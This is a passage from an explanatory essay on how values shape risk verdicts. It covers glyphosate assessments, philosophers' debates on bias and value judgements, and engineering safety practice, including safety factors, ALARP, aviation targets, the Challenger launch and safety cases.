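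In the same month, the EU's General Court rejected a challenge by the group Antidote Europe, which had asked the Commission to review the 2023 renewal and been refused. European Law Blog's *A Toxic Relationship?* explains that the court examined only the refusal, and that a group requesting such a review must raise substantial doubts about the original assessment. A manufacturer must supply evidence to get a pesticide approved, but once the Commission has approved it, the burden of proof moves to objectors who want the decision reopened. A separate challenge to the renewal itself was still undecided at the end of October 2026.

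### What the verdicts reveal about values

Changing one difference at a time helps show how much each mattered. If IARC had assessed pure glyphosate, it would still have had the trends in the mice, and if it had read the unpublished studies, it would have had more such trends. But if the European assessors had accepted significant trends as IARC did, they would have had six in the mouse studies alone, and would probably have had to choose at least the "suspected" category. The rules for weighing the evidence therefore seem to account for most of the disagreement. Honest and competent toxicologists could have reached either verdict, so their disagreement is not evidence that either side was corrupt.

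The influence of values is much harder to determine. An evaluator might require agreement between studies because chance results are common, or because she does not want farmers to lose a useful herbicide. Both reasons lead to the same rule and the same number of missed hazards, so the mouse counts cannot show which one she had.

The verdicts do not reveal the thresholds either. Suppose both bodies thought it 30 per cent probable that glyphosate causes cancer in people, but IARC's threshold for classifying it was 20 per cent and ECHA's was 50. IARC would classify it and ECHA would not, even though they agreed about the evidence. The same verdicts would follow if both had a threshold of 40 per cent and disagreed only about the evidence, with IARC putting the probability at 60 per cent and ECHA at 10. Neither body has published a probability or a numerical threshold, so an outsider cannot tell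 which case is closer to the truth.

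## When the influence of values becomes bias

Someone who holds that values should never affect the assessment of evidence can call any such influence bias. Those who reject this value-free ideal need another way to identify bias, because they accept that values should sometimes have an influence. They cannot object to the industry's bisphenol A studies just because commercial values influenced them. In *Science, Values, and the New Demarcation Problem*, Resnik and Elliott (2023) ask how it can be acceptable for an academic toxicologist to let concern for public health affect her reading of the data, but not for a company's toxicologist to design a study to protect profits.

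Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt named this difficulty in *The new demarcation problem* (2022). The problem is how to tell legitimate influences of values on science from illegitimate ones, whereas the old demarcation problem, associated with Karl Popper, was how to tell science from pseudoscience. In *Values, Bias and Replicability*, Sikorski (2024) suggests that critics of the value-free ideal cannot solve the new problem. He argues that anyone who accepts the influences that the ideal forbids must also accept some of the practices behind the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed to reappear when other researchers repeated the work.

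### Direct and indirect roles

Douglas's solution is to distinguish two roles a value can play in an assessor's reasoning. The role is direct when the value is itself a reason for a choice, and indirect when the value only affects how much evidence to demand, given the consequences of error. She allows both roles when scientists choose a topic or decide whether an experiment on animals is ethical, but only the indirect role when they describe data, interpret evidence or accept a theory.

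Two hypothetical assessors are reviewing a factory solvent. The first thinks that a missed hazard would kill workers, so she will not clear the solvent unless it is at least 99 per cent likely to be safe. Her concern for the workers plays an indirect role, because it sets her threshold without affecting her estimate of the danger. The second assessor reads a sound study in which the solvent gave rats liver tumours, but he gives it little weight because a ban would close the factory. Money plays a direct role here, because he treats the cost of a ban as a reason to doubt the finding, although that cost has no bearing on whether the solvent causes tumours in rats.

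He could legitimately have taken the money into account, for example by judging that needlessly closing the factory would be four times as bad as missing a hazard. By the threshold formula, he should then recommend a ban if the solvent is more than 80 per cent likely to be harmful, and otherwise clear it. Many people would find this callous, but a good enough study could still change his mind. An assessor who discounts studies because a ban is expensive will discount a better study too, since it makes the ban more likely.

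Resnik and Elliott object that values can corrupt research while playing only an indirect role. Companies have designed studies to suit their finances and suppressed unwelcome results without treating profit as evidence. Douglas could reply that a sponsor who picks a type of rat insensitive to the test substance to get a negative result is using values directly, because it wants that result whether or not it is true. But then whether the study counts as biased depends on why the sponsor chose the rat.

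### Motives that nobody can check

Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, argues that the distinction between direct and indirect roles is ambiguous, and he finds three versions of it. In the first, which is logical, values are never evidence for a hypothesis but can help set the rule for accepting it. The second separates believing a claim from accepting it as a basis for action. The third, which he thinks is Douglas's, separates the consequences a scientist intends from those that would follow from a mistake.

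The third version is the least clear. Scientists who foresee that a mistake could cause cancers and accept that risk have in a sense chosen it, so the harm may not be wholly unintended. A true finding may also have unexpected effects, which are neither intended nor caused by error. Elliott thinks Douglas could repair the definition, for example by calling a value indirect only when it concerns the consequences of error.

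He also asks why scientists should consider only those consequences. Someone who judges actions by their results would want to count all the good and bad consequences, including the benefits of being right. The threshold formula supports him. Wrongly refusing a safe drug deprives patients of the benefit they would have had from a correct approval, so an assessor cannot count that loss and ignore the benefit. The logical version avoids this problem by letting every consequence influence the threshold but none influence p, the probability that the product is safe.

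Elliott's more damaging objection is that direct and indirect uses of values are hard to tell apart in practice. He imagines a regulator who hates the chemical industry and chooses a model that tends to overestimate the harm from low doses. The regulator may want to avoid clearing a poison, which would be an indirect use of values, or he may want to cost the industry money, which would be a direct one. He may not know which motive led him to choose the model. If he works in a team of three and only one member wants to hurt the industry, it is unclear whether their joint paper counts as junk science. Outsiders are in a worse position, because they cannot observe his motives and journals rarely ask about them.

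One could test whether a regulator is biased by waiting to see if he changes his mind as the evidence improves. Elliott replies that this takes too long to settle a current dispute, and that a stubborn regulator can always say he considers the consequences of error especially dire. If he says a missed hazard is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, he can justify refusing a product that is 99.8 per cent likely to be safe.

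Elliott concludes that the distinction may work as an ideal but is a poor tool for policing science. Douglas can accept much of this and still advise assessors to examine their own reasoning. A regulator judging someone else's study, however, needs a test that does not depend on knowing how the researchers reasoned.

### Whether values can ever be evidence

Douglas forbids the direct role because she thinks it amounts to wishful thinking: "Values are not evidence; wishing does not make it so." Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, replies that a moral argument is more disciplined than a wish. Someone who defends using rats in a vaccine study can cite how many people the vaccine may help and how little the rats will suffer, but not the researchers' need to relieve their boredom. Lewens then argues that some scientific hypotheses are partly evaluative,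 and that disciplined moral reasoning can support them.

He draws on Anna Alexandrova's idea of a mixed claim, an empirical claim in which the definition of at least one variable depends on a value judgement. For example, the claim that happiness does not always improve well-being is mixed because nobody can test it without deciding what it is for a life to go well.

One view is that values settle only how an outcome is defined, before any testing begins. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, England's public health agency counted any death after a positive test as a COVID-19 death because it wanted to avoid undercounting. It later counted only deaths within 28 days of a positive test. The agency had practical reasons for each definition, but once it had chosen one, its values were no reason to report a higher or lower count than that definition produced.

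Lewens grants that this reply works for many mixed claims. But scientists sometimes do research to find out which definition to use, and he gives an example from conservation biology. In 2012 Richard Frankham and colleagues compared definitions of "species" by how well they would serve conservation. Under one definition, isolated populations count as separate species as soon as biologists can tell them apart. Conservationists who use it may refuse to mix small groups, which then become inbred. Under a very broad definition, they may cross populations adapted to different conditions, whose offspring can be poorly adapted to either. Frankham's team favoured a definition based on the ability to interbreed because it balances these dangers. The value of biodiversity was part of their case for it.

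A defender of Douglas could say that this part of the work is not science. Lewens answers that scientists wrote the paper and a scientific journal published it. He adds that restricting science to work that uses only empirical evidence would make Douglas's rule true by definition.

Lewens is probably right that a rule covering every claim scientists defend would be too broad, but his example does not justify the assessor's decision to discount the rat study. Frankham's team used the value of biodiversity to recommend a definition, and that value is no evidence of whether two populations can interbreed. In toxicology, the value of workers' health could help to show that a two-year study is the right test for a solvent, but not that the solvent caused the tumours. Lewens leaves open whether values can support claims that are not mixed, and gives no example in which they do.

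### How people judge unwelcome studies

If assessors cannot reliably observe their own motives, experiments may reveal bias that introspection misses. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited students who strongly supported or strongly opposed the death penalty. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The experimenters swapped the two studies' methods for half of the students, so a general preference for one method could not explain the results. Students on both sides judged the study that supported their view to be more convincing and better conducted. After reading both, they reported that their views had become more extreme.

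The difference in ratings looks like bias, but a reasonable person could show it too. Imagine that 80 per cent of studies are sound and give the right answer, while the other 20 per cent are flawed and are right only half the time. Two toxicologists read a study that found a chemical harmless. Beforehand, one thought it 90 per cent likely to be harmful and the other thought it 10 per cent likely. For the first toxicologist, the probability that the study is flawed is

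0.10 / (0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90) ≈ 0.56

The same calculation gives about 0.12 for the second. Neither has made a mistake, because a surprising result is more likely to come from a flawed study, just as a thermometer that shows 50 degrees in a cool room is probably broken.

Under the same model, reading two equally reliable studies with opposite findings should not make either toxicologist's view more extreme. After reading the study that found no harm, the first toxicologist should lower her probability of harm from 90 per cent to 50, and the second should lower his from 10 per cent to about 1. If they then read the study that found harm, they should return to 90 and 10.

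It matters, then, whether people become more extreme, and later evidence is mixed. Lord, Ross and Lepper asked students to report how their views had changed. Psychologists who instead measured attitudes before and after the reading often found little or no polarisation, although people still preferred the studies that agreed with them. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge did find polarisation in 2006, on gun control and affirmative action. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three survey experiments, one on the death penalty, and found that people on both sides generally moved in the direction of the evidence they were given.

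These experiments are weak evidence of how often toxicologists misread studies. The participants were mostly students or members of the public, reading short summaries on political subjects, and nothing depended on their answers. Training might protect an expert from bias, but it might also help her find fault with results she dislikes.

In a survey published in 1992, Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic found that toxicologists who worked in industry tended to see chemicals as less risky than those in universities or government did. Unlike the student experiments, this shows a difference among people who assess chemicals for a living, but it does not show who was biased. Working for a company may change a toxicologist's views, but people who already think chemicals are fairly safe may be more willing to work for one, and those who do may know more about how much of a chemical people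 encounter. Because the survey asked about general attitudes, it also does not show whether employment affects how toxicologists read evidence. To test that, researchers would have to give toxicologists the same study with the result reversed for half of them, as Lord, Ross and Lepper did with their students.

### Breaking the rules of a field

In *Bias and values in scientific research*, Wilholt (2009) argues that research can be defective because of what its authors or sponsors wanted to find, even if no research is wholly free of values. He defines bias as breaking a research community's conventional standards, written or unwritten, to make a preferred result more likely. No fact determines exactly how a field should balance missed hazards against false alarms, but researchers can rely on one another's results only if they know roughly what balance everyone is using. A researcher who secretly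 uses a different balance abuses their trust.

Ohnesorge (2020), in *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, describes one of Wilholt's cases, in which chemical manufacturers funded research on vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic. A study had linked the gas to liver and brain cancer. In an industry-funded review, the epidemiologist Richard Doll left the brain cancers out of his calculation of the death rate, arguing that nobody had independently confirmed that link. One could defend this as a strict threshold chosen to avoid a costly false alarm. Under Wilholt's criterion, toxicologists can object without first settling what plastic is worth if they can show that Doll broke a standard of their field to get the answer his sponsors preferred.

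Wilholt's definition of bias deals fairly well with an honest assessor whose values are unpopular. Suppose she considers a missed hazard 999 times as bad as a false alarm, announces this, and applies it to every product. She departs from convention, but she is not biased by this definition because she is not trying to reach a particular verdict. The definition still depends on motives, but outsiders can at least check whether an assessor breached a convention.

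Defining bias as a breach of a community's conventions works badly when the convention itself is at fault. Ohnesorge's example is the first phase of drug trials in people, which looks mainly for harm. By one estimate, companies leave 95 per cent of the results unpublished. Withholding them breaks no convention, but it deprives evaluators of evidence about the dangers of the drug and of similar ones. Ohnesorge argues that publishing the results would make it easier to detect harms without making it harder to detect benefits. He therefore treats conventions as provisional, like the early choice of a substance for thermometers. Physicists had to agree on one before they could know which expanded most evenly, but they later tested the candidates against one another.

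Wilholt holds that every choice of method trades one kind of error against the other or against speed, but Ohnesorge's example suggests that some choices are simply worse. The pairwise test in the glyphosate dispute was another such choice, since it missed far more hazards than the trend test at a similar limit on false alarms. An evaluator has a reason to reject a method that does worse on one kind of error and no better on the other, however she weighs the two. But many disputed choices are real trade-offs, which this argument cannot settle.

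### Criticism, openness and public consent

Longino looks for objectivity in the community rather than in the individual. She asks whether a field has public venues for criticism and whether its members respond to criticism, share some standards, and give one another's arguments a fair hearing regardless of status. Such a community welcomes assessors with unpopular values because they may notice assumptions that everyone else shares. A bad convention that everyone in the field accepts is harder to correct, because Longino's criteria would require the field to listen to outside critics but do not guarantee that any will appear.

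Resnik and Elliott add that money can distort the exchange. If a company can afford ten studies and the government only one, criticism may not correct the imbalance. A regulator also has a deadline, which may come before the critics have finished.

Another proposal is that scientists should disclose their values so that readers can allow for them. This works well for the honest assessor. If she reports a probability of 0.995 and a threshold of 0.999, readers with a threshold below 0.995 can see that they would have cleared the product. But disclosure would not excuse the assessor who discounted the rat study. Even if he admitted that he did so to save the factory, his estimate of the danger would still be wrong. People also cannot disclose a value judgement they have not noticed, and such judgements are likely to go unnoticed in a community with a long-standing convention.

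Some philosophers instead ask whether the public endorses the values. Kristen Intemann argues that scientists should use values to serve democratically endorsed aims. On this view, the honest assessor should not impose her ratio of 999 when she works for a public agency, however carefully she reads the data. That seems right about her authority, but it does not show that her science is biased. Resnik and Elliott point out that people disagree deeply about many of the relevant values, so there may be no endorsed answer to follow. A majority can also approve a flawed convention, particularly if nobody has explained its effects. A vote could settle how many false alarms the public will accept to avoid one missed hazard, but the number of rats with tumours has to be determined from the evidence.

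Resnik and Elliott doubt that any single criterion will work. They list 18 norms, including honesty, rigour, openness and social responsibility, and judge a study by how well it meets them overall. This allows for the many ways research can go wrong, but they concede that the norms can conflict, and two reviewers who weigh them differently could disagree about the same study. Wagner (2022), in *No One Solution to the “New Demarcation Problem”*, suggests dividing the problem by audience and policy setting.

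It helps to separate the estimate of p from the threshold. An assessor's wishes are not a reason to change the estimate, even if she discloses them or a popular vote supports them. For the threshold, it makes sense to ask whose values she used, whether she had the authority to use them and whether she disclosed them.

### Practices that limit bias

Fixing the threshold and the method of analysis before seeing the results prevents an assessor from adjusting them to suit the verdict she wants. Suppose that each of two independent tests has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real hazard. An assessor who commits to one test will miss the hazard 20 per cent of the time. If she can run both and report only the more reassuring result, she will miss it 36 per cent of the time, because both tests detect it in only 64 per cent of cases. If the chemical is harmless and each test has a 5 per cent false-positive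 rate, an assessor who reports only the more alarming result will raise a false alarm almost 10 per cent of the time.

An assessor who hates the chemical industry can still choose an extreme threshold, but she has to state it before she knows the result. Others can then check whether she applies it to every product, even if they do not know her motives. A threshold fixed in advance is not necessarily a good one. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change a plan, and they should record and explain any change.

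Blinding can help keep values from biasing the estimate. A second pathologist can reread the slides without knowing which animals received the chemical, and a committee can judge a study's methods before it learns the result or the sponsor. If the assessor who wanted to save the factory had rated the rat study's methods first, he could not have discounted the study for its result. Blinding was less effective for the dioxin slides, because liver damage revealed which animals had received high doses. Blinding also does not correct a pathologist's leniency towards all the slides. If tumours occur in 10 per cent of control animals and 30 per cent of exposed ones, a pathologist who overlooks a third of all tumours will report about 7 and 20 per cent. Although she has treated both groups equally, the difference between them has shrunk from 20 percentage points to about 13, which a small study might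 easily fail to detect.

Assessors can also report how the verdict changes with the assumed cost of error. Suppose a committee thinks a drug is 97 per cent likely to be safe but considers anything from 94 to 98 per cent defensible. It could publish this table:

| Probability that the drug is safe | Missed hazard 9 times as bad as a false alarm | 30 times as bad | 99 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
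| 0.94 | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.97 | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.98 | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

Only people who choose a ratio of 30 still need to argue about the probability. The table also makes it harder to present a disagreement about values as a disagreement about evidence.

Such a table is only as reliable as its probabilities. If the committee has already discounted a study because of who paid for it or what it found, every row will reflect that choice. The committee can recalculate the table with and without the disputed studies, but it still has to decide which studies to treat as disputed. Elliott recommends forums in which scientists, members of the public and affected groups examine together how values have influenced the research. These would let people outside the committee challenge its decision.

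## How engineers decide that a system is safe enough

Engineers routinely fix thresholds in advance. A bridge designer can't wait to see whether her bridge collapses, so she follows rules that set how strong it must be. Committees, regulators and courts wrote those rules, and in each case they had to judge how much safety is worth.

### Safety factors

The simplest rule is the safety factor, the ratio between the load a structure can bear and the greatest load it is expected to bear. A bridge with a factor of 2 should carry twice its heaviest expected traffic. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) traces the term to a British manual of 1858 and reports that a German railway engineer recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s.

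Hansson lists five things that safety factors guard against: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, errors in the theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human mistakes. Only the first two are easy to describe with probabilities, and even then the estimated chance of failure can depend heavily on which distribution the engineer assumes. Suppose the load on a bridge averages 100 tonnes and its strength averages 250 tonnes, each with a standard deviation of 25. If both follow a bell curve, the load will exceed the strength about once in 90,000 cases. If both follow a lognormal curve, which has a longer upper tail, the figure is about once in 5,000. An engineer with a few dozen measurements can't tell which curve is right, because the two differ mainly in extreme cases that she has never observed.

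The size of a safety factor depends on the drawbacks of extra strength as well as on what is uncertain. Lift ropes typically have factors of around ten. US officials settled on 1.5 for aircraft structures in the 1930s, and the figure is still in use. An aircraft with a factor of ten would be too heavy to fly, so passengers accept a thinner margin, and manufacturers compensate with closer testing and inspection. The officials who chose 1.5 judged this a reasonable exchange.

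Hansson defends such margins with the imaginary case of a shipbuilder who has designed an "unsinkable" ship. A risk analysis estimates that lifeboats would cost more than $1,000 million for each life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the analysis gives a one in a billion chance of sinking, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it is badly mistaken and the real figure is one in a thousand, the overall chance is about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

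The 1 per cent is a guess, though, and Hansson's argument does not show when to stop adding safeguards. The same reasoning would also support a second set of lifeboats, to guard against errors in the design of the first.

### Reasonable practicability

British law limits how far employers must go to reduce risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires them to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually express as making risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The courts had already interpreted the phrase in 1949, in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a case about a miner killed when an unsupported roadway collapsed. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace regulator, the judgment means that an employer may refuse a practicable safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would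 remove.

To apply this rule, someone has to choose a price for a death and a number for "grossly". HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, of which £570,000 covers financial losses such as lost output and £1,694,000 is for the loss of life. An older guide for inspectors, HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, takes its figures partly from government research on road accidents, in which researchers asked people what they would pay for small reductions in risk. That guide also doubles the value for a death from cancer, which reflects a judgement that some ways of dying are worse than others.

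HSE has no formula for how far costs may exceed benefits, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE offered to the inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987. These allow costs of up to 3 times the benefits for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public and 10 times for high risks to the public. Inspectors of other hazardous installations use similar rules of thumb.

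HSE's checklist includes a worked example of a chemical plant with a life of 25 years and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people. With the current value of a death, and leaving injuries aside, the benefit of eliminating the explosion is

20 × £2,264,000 × 0.00001 × 25 = £11,320

Suppose a blast-proof design costs £50,000, about 4.4 times its benefit. If the company has to spend up to 10 times the benefit, the limit is £113,200 and it must adopt the design. If the factor is 3, the limit is £33,960 and it may refuse. Engineers who agree about the explosion, the deaths and the price can still disagree about whether the company must adopt the design, because the factor expresses how much more weight to give the people at risk than the company that pays. On average the design would prevent 0.005 deaths, at £10 million per death prevented. A factor of 3 requires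 the company to spend up to about £6.8 million per death prevented, and a factor of 10 up to about £22.6 million.

In HSE's own version, which uses 2003 prices and counts injuries, the benefit is £9,283 and the company might have to spend about ten times that, or £93,000. HSE considers a multiple above 10 unlikely for such a plant but expects the company to justify using a smaller one.

The factual inputs can matter as much as the disproportion factor. HSE warns that these inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the explosion were three times as likely as the analysts think, the benefit would be £33,960, and even a disproportion factor of 3 would require the company to spend the £50,000. HSE would therefore find the company's refusal unconvincing unless the company showed that it had used cautious inputs. A company also may not use such a calculation to avoid established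 good practice or to defend an intolerable risk.

### Who sets the limits

In 1986, Sir Frank Layfield, who led the Sizewell B inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on which risks are intolerable. HSE (1988) responded with a framework for nuclear power, which other industries later adopted. In this framework, a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances. A chance below 1 in 1 million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE based the limit for workers on the risk that people in the most dangerous ordinary jobs already faced. The fact that people put up with a risk is some evidence that they find it tolerable, but they may have had little choice.

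In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the British government argues that the nuclear industry has become too cautious. It objects to a target that limits the public's yearly radiation dose from a nuclear site to 0.02 millisieverts, when the average person receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. It says the target leads regulators to impose costly upgrades "where there are no health benefits". But it keeps the standard model of radiation, which implies that every dose carries some risk, as did the straight line that US regulators drew for dioxin. At the usual estimate of about 5 per cent per sievert, 0.02 millisieverts carries a one in a million chance of a fatal cancer. If 10,000 people received that dose every year, the expected toll would be one death every hundred years. By HSE's figures, preventing it would be worth about £23,000 a year, or £226,000 with a factor of 10.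 An upgrade costing millions a year would fail the test by a wide margin, so the government could be right to object to the upgrades, but its own model implies that they would have a small health benefit.

Lawyers also disagree about gross disproportion. In *Quantum v Baker*, as the law firm Burges Salmon reports, a judge called it "an unjustified gloss" on an Act that requires only what is reasonably practicable. In November 2025, a government taskforce proposed replacing gross disproportion with a proportionality test. According to *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026), the new test would take into account factors including the hazard, the cost and whether a safety measure might prevent a desirable activity, and the change could affect every high-hazard industry. The government responded with a more limited promise to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear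 industry.

Some engineers already compare the costs and benefits of safety measures without giving safety extra weight. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) considers software that looks for flaws in X-rays of welds. It holds that the software's risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) once further checking costs more than it saves. For 100 X-rays showing one type of flaw, it values further checking at up to £5,107. Multiplying the savings by a factor of 3 to give safety extra weight would justify paying up to about £15,300. A factor of 1 makes sense if the same people bear the risk and the cost, but it is harder to defend when a company saves the money and its neighbours bear the risk of an explosion.

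Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, who study science policy at the University of Sussex, argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the reforms play down safety risks and deny that there are trade-offs. Lowering the factor from 10 to 3 is a trade-off, since it permits some deaths that companies would have had to prevent under the old factor. The change may still be worthwhile if delays to nuclear power cause more harm through pollution and climate change.

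Fixed limits at least have the advantage that everyone knows them. *Too Close To Home* (2026), by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes a pass-or-fail test for British reactor sites, which scores the surrounding population up to 30 kilometres away. Roughly, a site fails if any of twelve slices around the reactor has more than 5,000 people per square kilometre, or if the area as a whole has more than 1,000. A developer can check a site against these limits before spending money on plans. The firm calls the choice of what counts as acceptable "an inherently political and philosophical art", and it remains one even when the limits are expressed as numbers.

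### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation has the best-known numerical target. For large passenger aircraft, each failure condition that would be catastrophic, meaning that it would probably destroy the aircraft and kill people, should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators reached this number from the accident record. Airliners had been suffering about one serious accident per million hours, and about a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Assuming that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, each can have

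(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) / 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The regulators thus used past safety as the standard for new aircraft. They also chose to limit the rate of accidents rather than the number. The target allows about three such accidents a year if airliners fly 30 million hours, and about nine if traffic trebles. The figure of 100 conditions was a convenient assumption.

No manufacturer could show by testing that a system meets the target. By the rule of three, the system would have to run for three billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying continuously, or a thousand years for a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. In 1993 the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that if all you know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, there is only about an even chance that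 it will run for as many hours again.

Redundancy can bring a system within the target, but only if the duplicate parts rarely fail from the same cause. Suppose two computers can each fly the aircraft, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate engineers can establish with 300,000 hours of testing. If the failures are independent, the chance of both computers failing in the same hour is one in ten billion, well within the target. But if 1 per cent of failures have a cause that disables both computers, such as the same error in their software, the chance rises to about one in ten million, a hundred times worse than the target. Engineers would again need billions of hours to rule out such shared causes by testing the pair.

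In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers wrote programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran each one on a million test cases. Several programs failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because different people found the same parts of the problem hard. The programmers were students, and professionals might do better, but engineers can't assume so.

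Certification relies on evidence about how people designed and checked the system. A committee from industry and government wrote the main standard for aircraft software, which sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would be minor. For the most critical software, engineers must trace every requirement to the code and show that each condition in a logical decision can affect the outcome by itself. These are sensible ways to find mistakes. The committee judged that meeting all 71 objectives was enough, but no one has shown that doing so makes a failure as rare as one in a billion hours.

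An early mistake in classifying a hazard can affect every later stage of the safety process. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down, and Boeing rated unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. On one flight in 2018 and another in 2019, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered the software. The pilots could not recover, and 346 people died. Boeing's error was partly a factual one about how quickly pilots react amid several alarms, but it also led engineers to demand less evidence and less redundancy than they would have for a catastrophic failure.

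### The burden of proof and the *Challenger* launch

When evidence is too weak to show either that a system is safe or that it is dangerous, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. British law puts this burden on the employer, who has to show that a further measure was not reasonably practicable. Under the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, a launch operator must likewise show that its risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) before it can have a licence. Whoever sets such a rule decides who bears the consequences of uncertainty. If nobody knows whether a rocket is safe, the operator cannot launch it, and the people living nearby are not exposed to the risk.

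NASA normally followed the same rule, and its contractors had to show that they were ready to fly. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, held a teleconference with NASA managers about launching *Challenger* the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments, and the forecast implied that the rings would be at about 29°F (−2°C). Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly to hold back the hot gas. In a bench test the year before, a ring at 75°F had lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds when the gap widened, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

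The engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous flight, which had also had the worst leak of soot past a primary ring. But their chart of ring temperatures listed only one other flight, at 75°F, which had leaked too, and four ground firings at 47 to 52°F, which had not. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, thought the data did not show that cold caused the leaks. He asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company reversed its recommendation and described the temperature data as "not conclusive". *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven crew members died.

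Boisjoly testified that the engineers had been expected to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the Challenger launch was unsafe, the reverse of the usual practice. Thiokol's head of engineering said much the same. If the temperature data were inconclusive, NASA's normal rule required keeping the shuttle on the ground, but the rule the engineers thought they faced that night allowed it to launch.

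The presidential commission that investigated the accident later printed two graphs. The first plotted ring damage against temperature for the seven flights that had any, which ranged from 53 to 75°F, and showed no obvious pattern. The second added the 16 flights without damage, all of them at 66°F or warmer. Together they show that all four flights below 65°F had damaged rings, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

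C(7,4) / C(23,4) = 35 / 8,855 ≈ 0.004

This somewhat overstates the evidence, because I chose the dividing line after seeing the data, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

The undamaged flights reveal the pattern because none of them took place in the cold, although a flight without damage can seem uninformative. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley fitted a model to all 23 flights. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic failure of the joints was at least 13 per cent at 31°F, and that waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 per cent.

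Michael Lavine, another statistician, objected in 1991 that no earlier shuttle had launched below 53°F, and that other models fitted the same flights about as well but gave very different predictions for 31°F. This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 13 per cent, but it does little to support launching. If waiting reduced the chance of disaster by 11 percentage points, it was the better choice as long as losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as a delay. If the true reduction was only a tenth of that, the loss would have to be more than about 91 times as bad, and few people would rate it lower than that.

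The design writer Edward Tufte argued in 1997 that a proper graph of temperature and damage would have stopped the launch. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that the engineers did not have ring temperatures that night for all the earlier flights. They added that Tufte had mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures, and had combined scorching of the rings with leaks past them, although the engineers feared the leaks. Their reply shows that the engineers did not hide a pattern they could see. It also makes the burden of proof more important, because people with one evening to prepare and incomplete records can rarely prove that something is dangerous.

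NASA had also come to treat its successes as proof of safety. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while many engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. The 24 flights before *Challenger* could not support the managers' figure, since they were compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12 per cent. Feynman also objected to a claim that the rings had a safety factor of three, which rested on the fact that hot gas had burned them to only a third of the depth at which they would fail. The designers had not meant the rings to burn at all. He compared this to finding a bridge beam cracked a third of the way through and claiming a safety factor of three because the bridge had not collapsed.

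### Safety cases and the Nimrod Review

In many industries, an operator that bears the burden of proof discharges it with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper mainly about safety cases for AI, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. It dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Whoever writes the case starts with a claim, such as that fire will not destroy an aircraft, and divides it into smaller ones, for example that fuel cannot reach any hot surface and that, if it did, the crew could put out the fire. Each smaller claim then needs evidence. Calling a system "acceptably" safe is a value judgement, which the operator makes first, although a regulator or customer may reject it.

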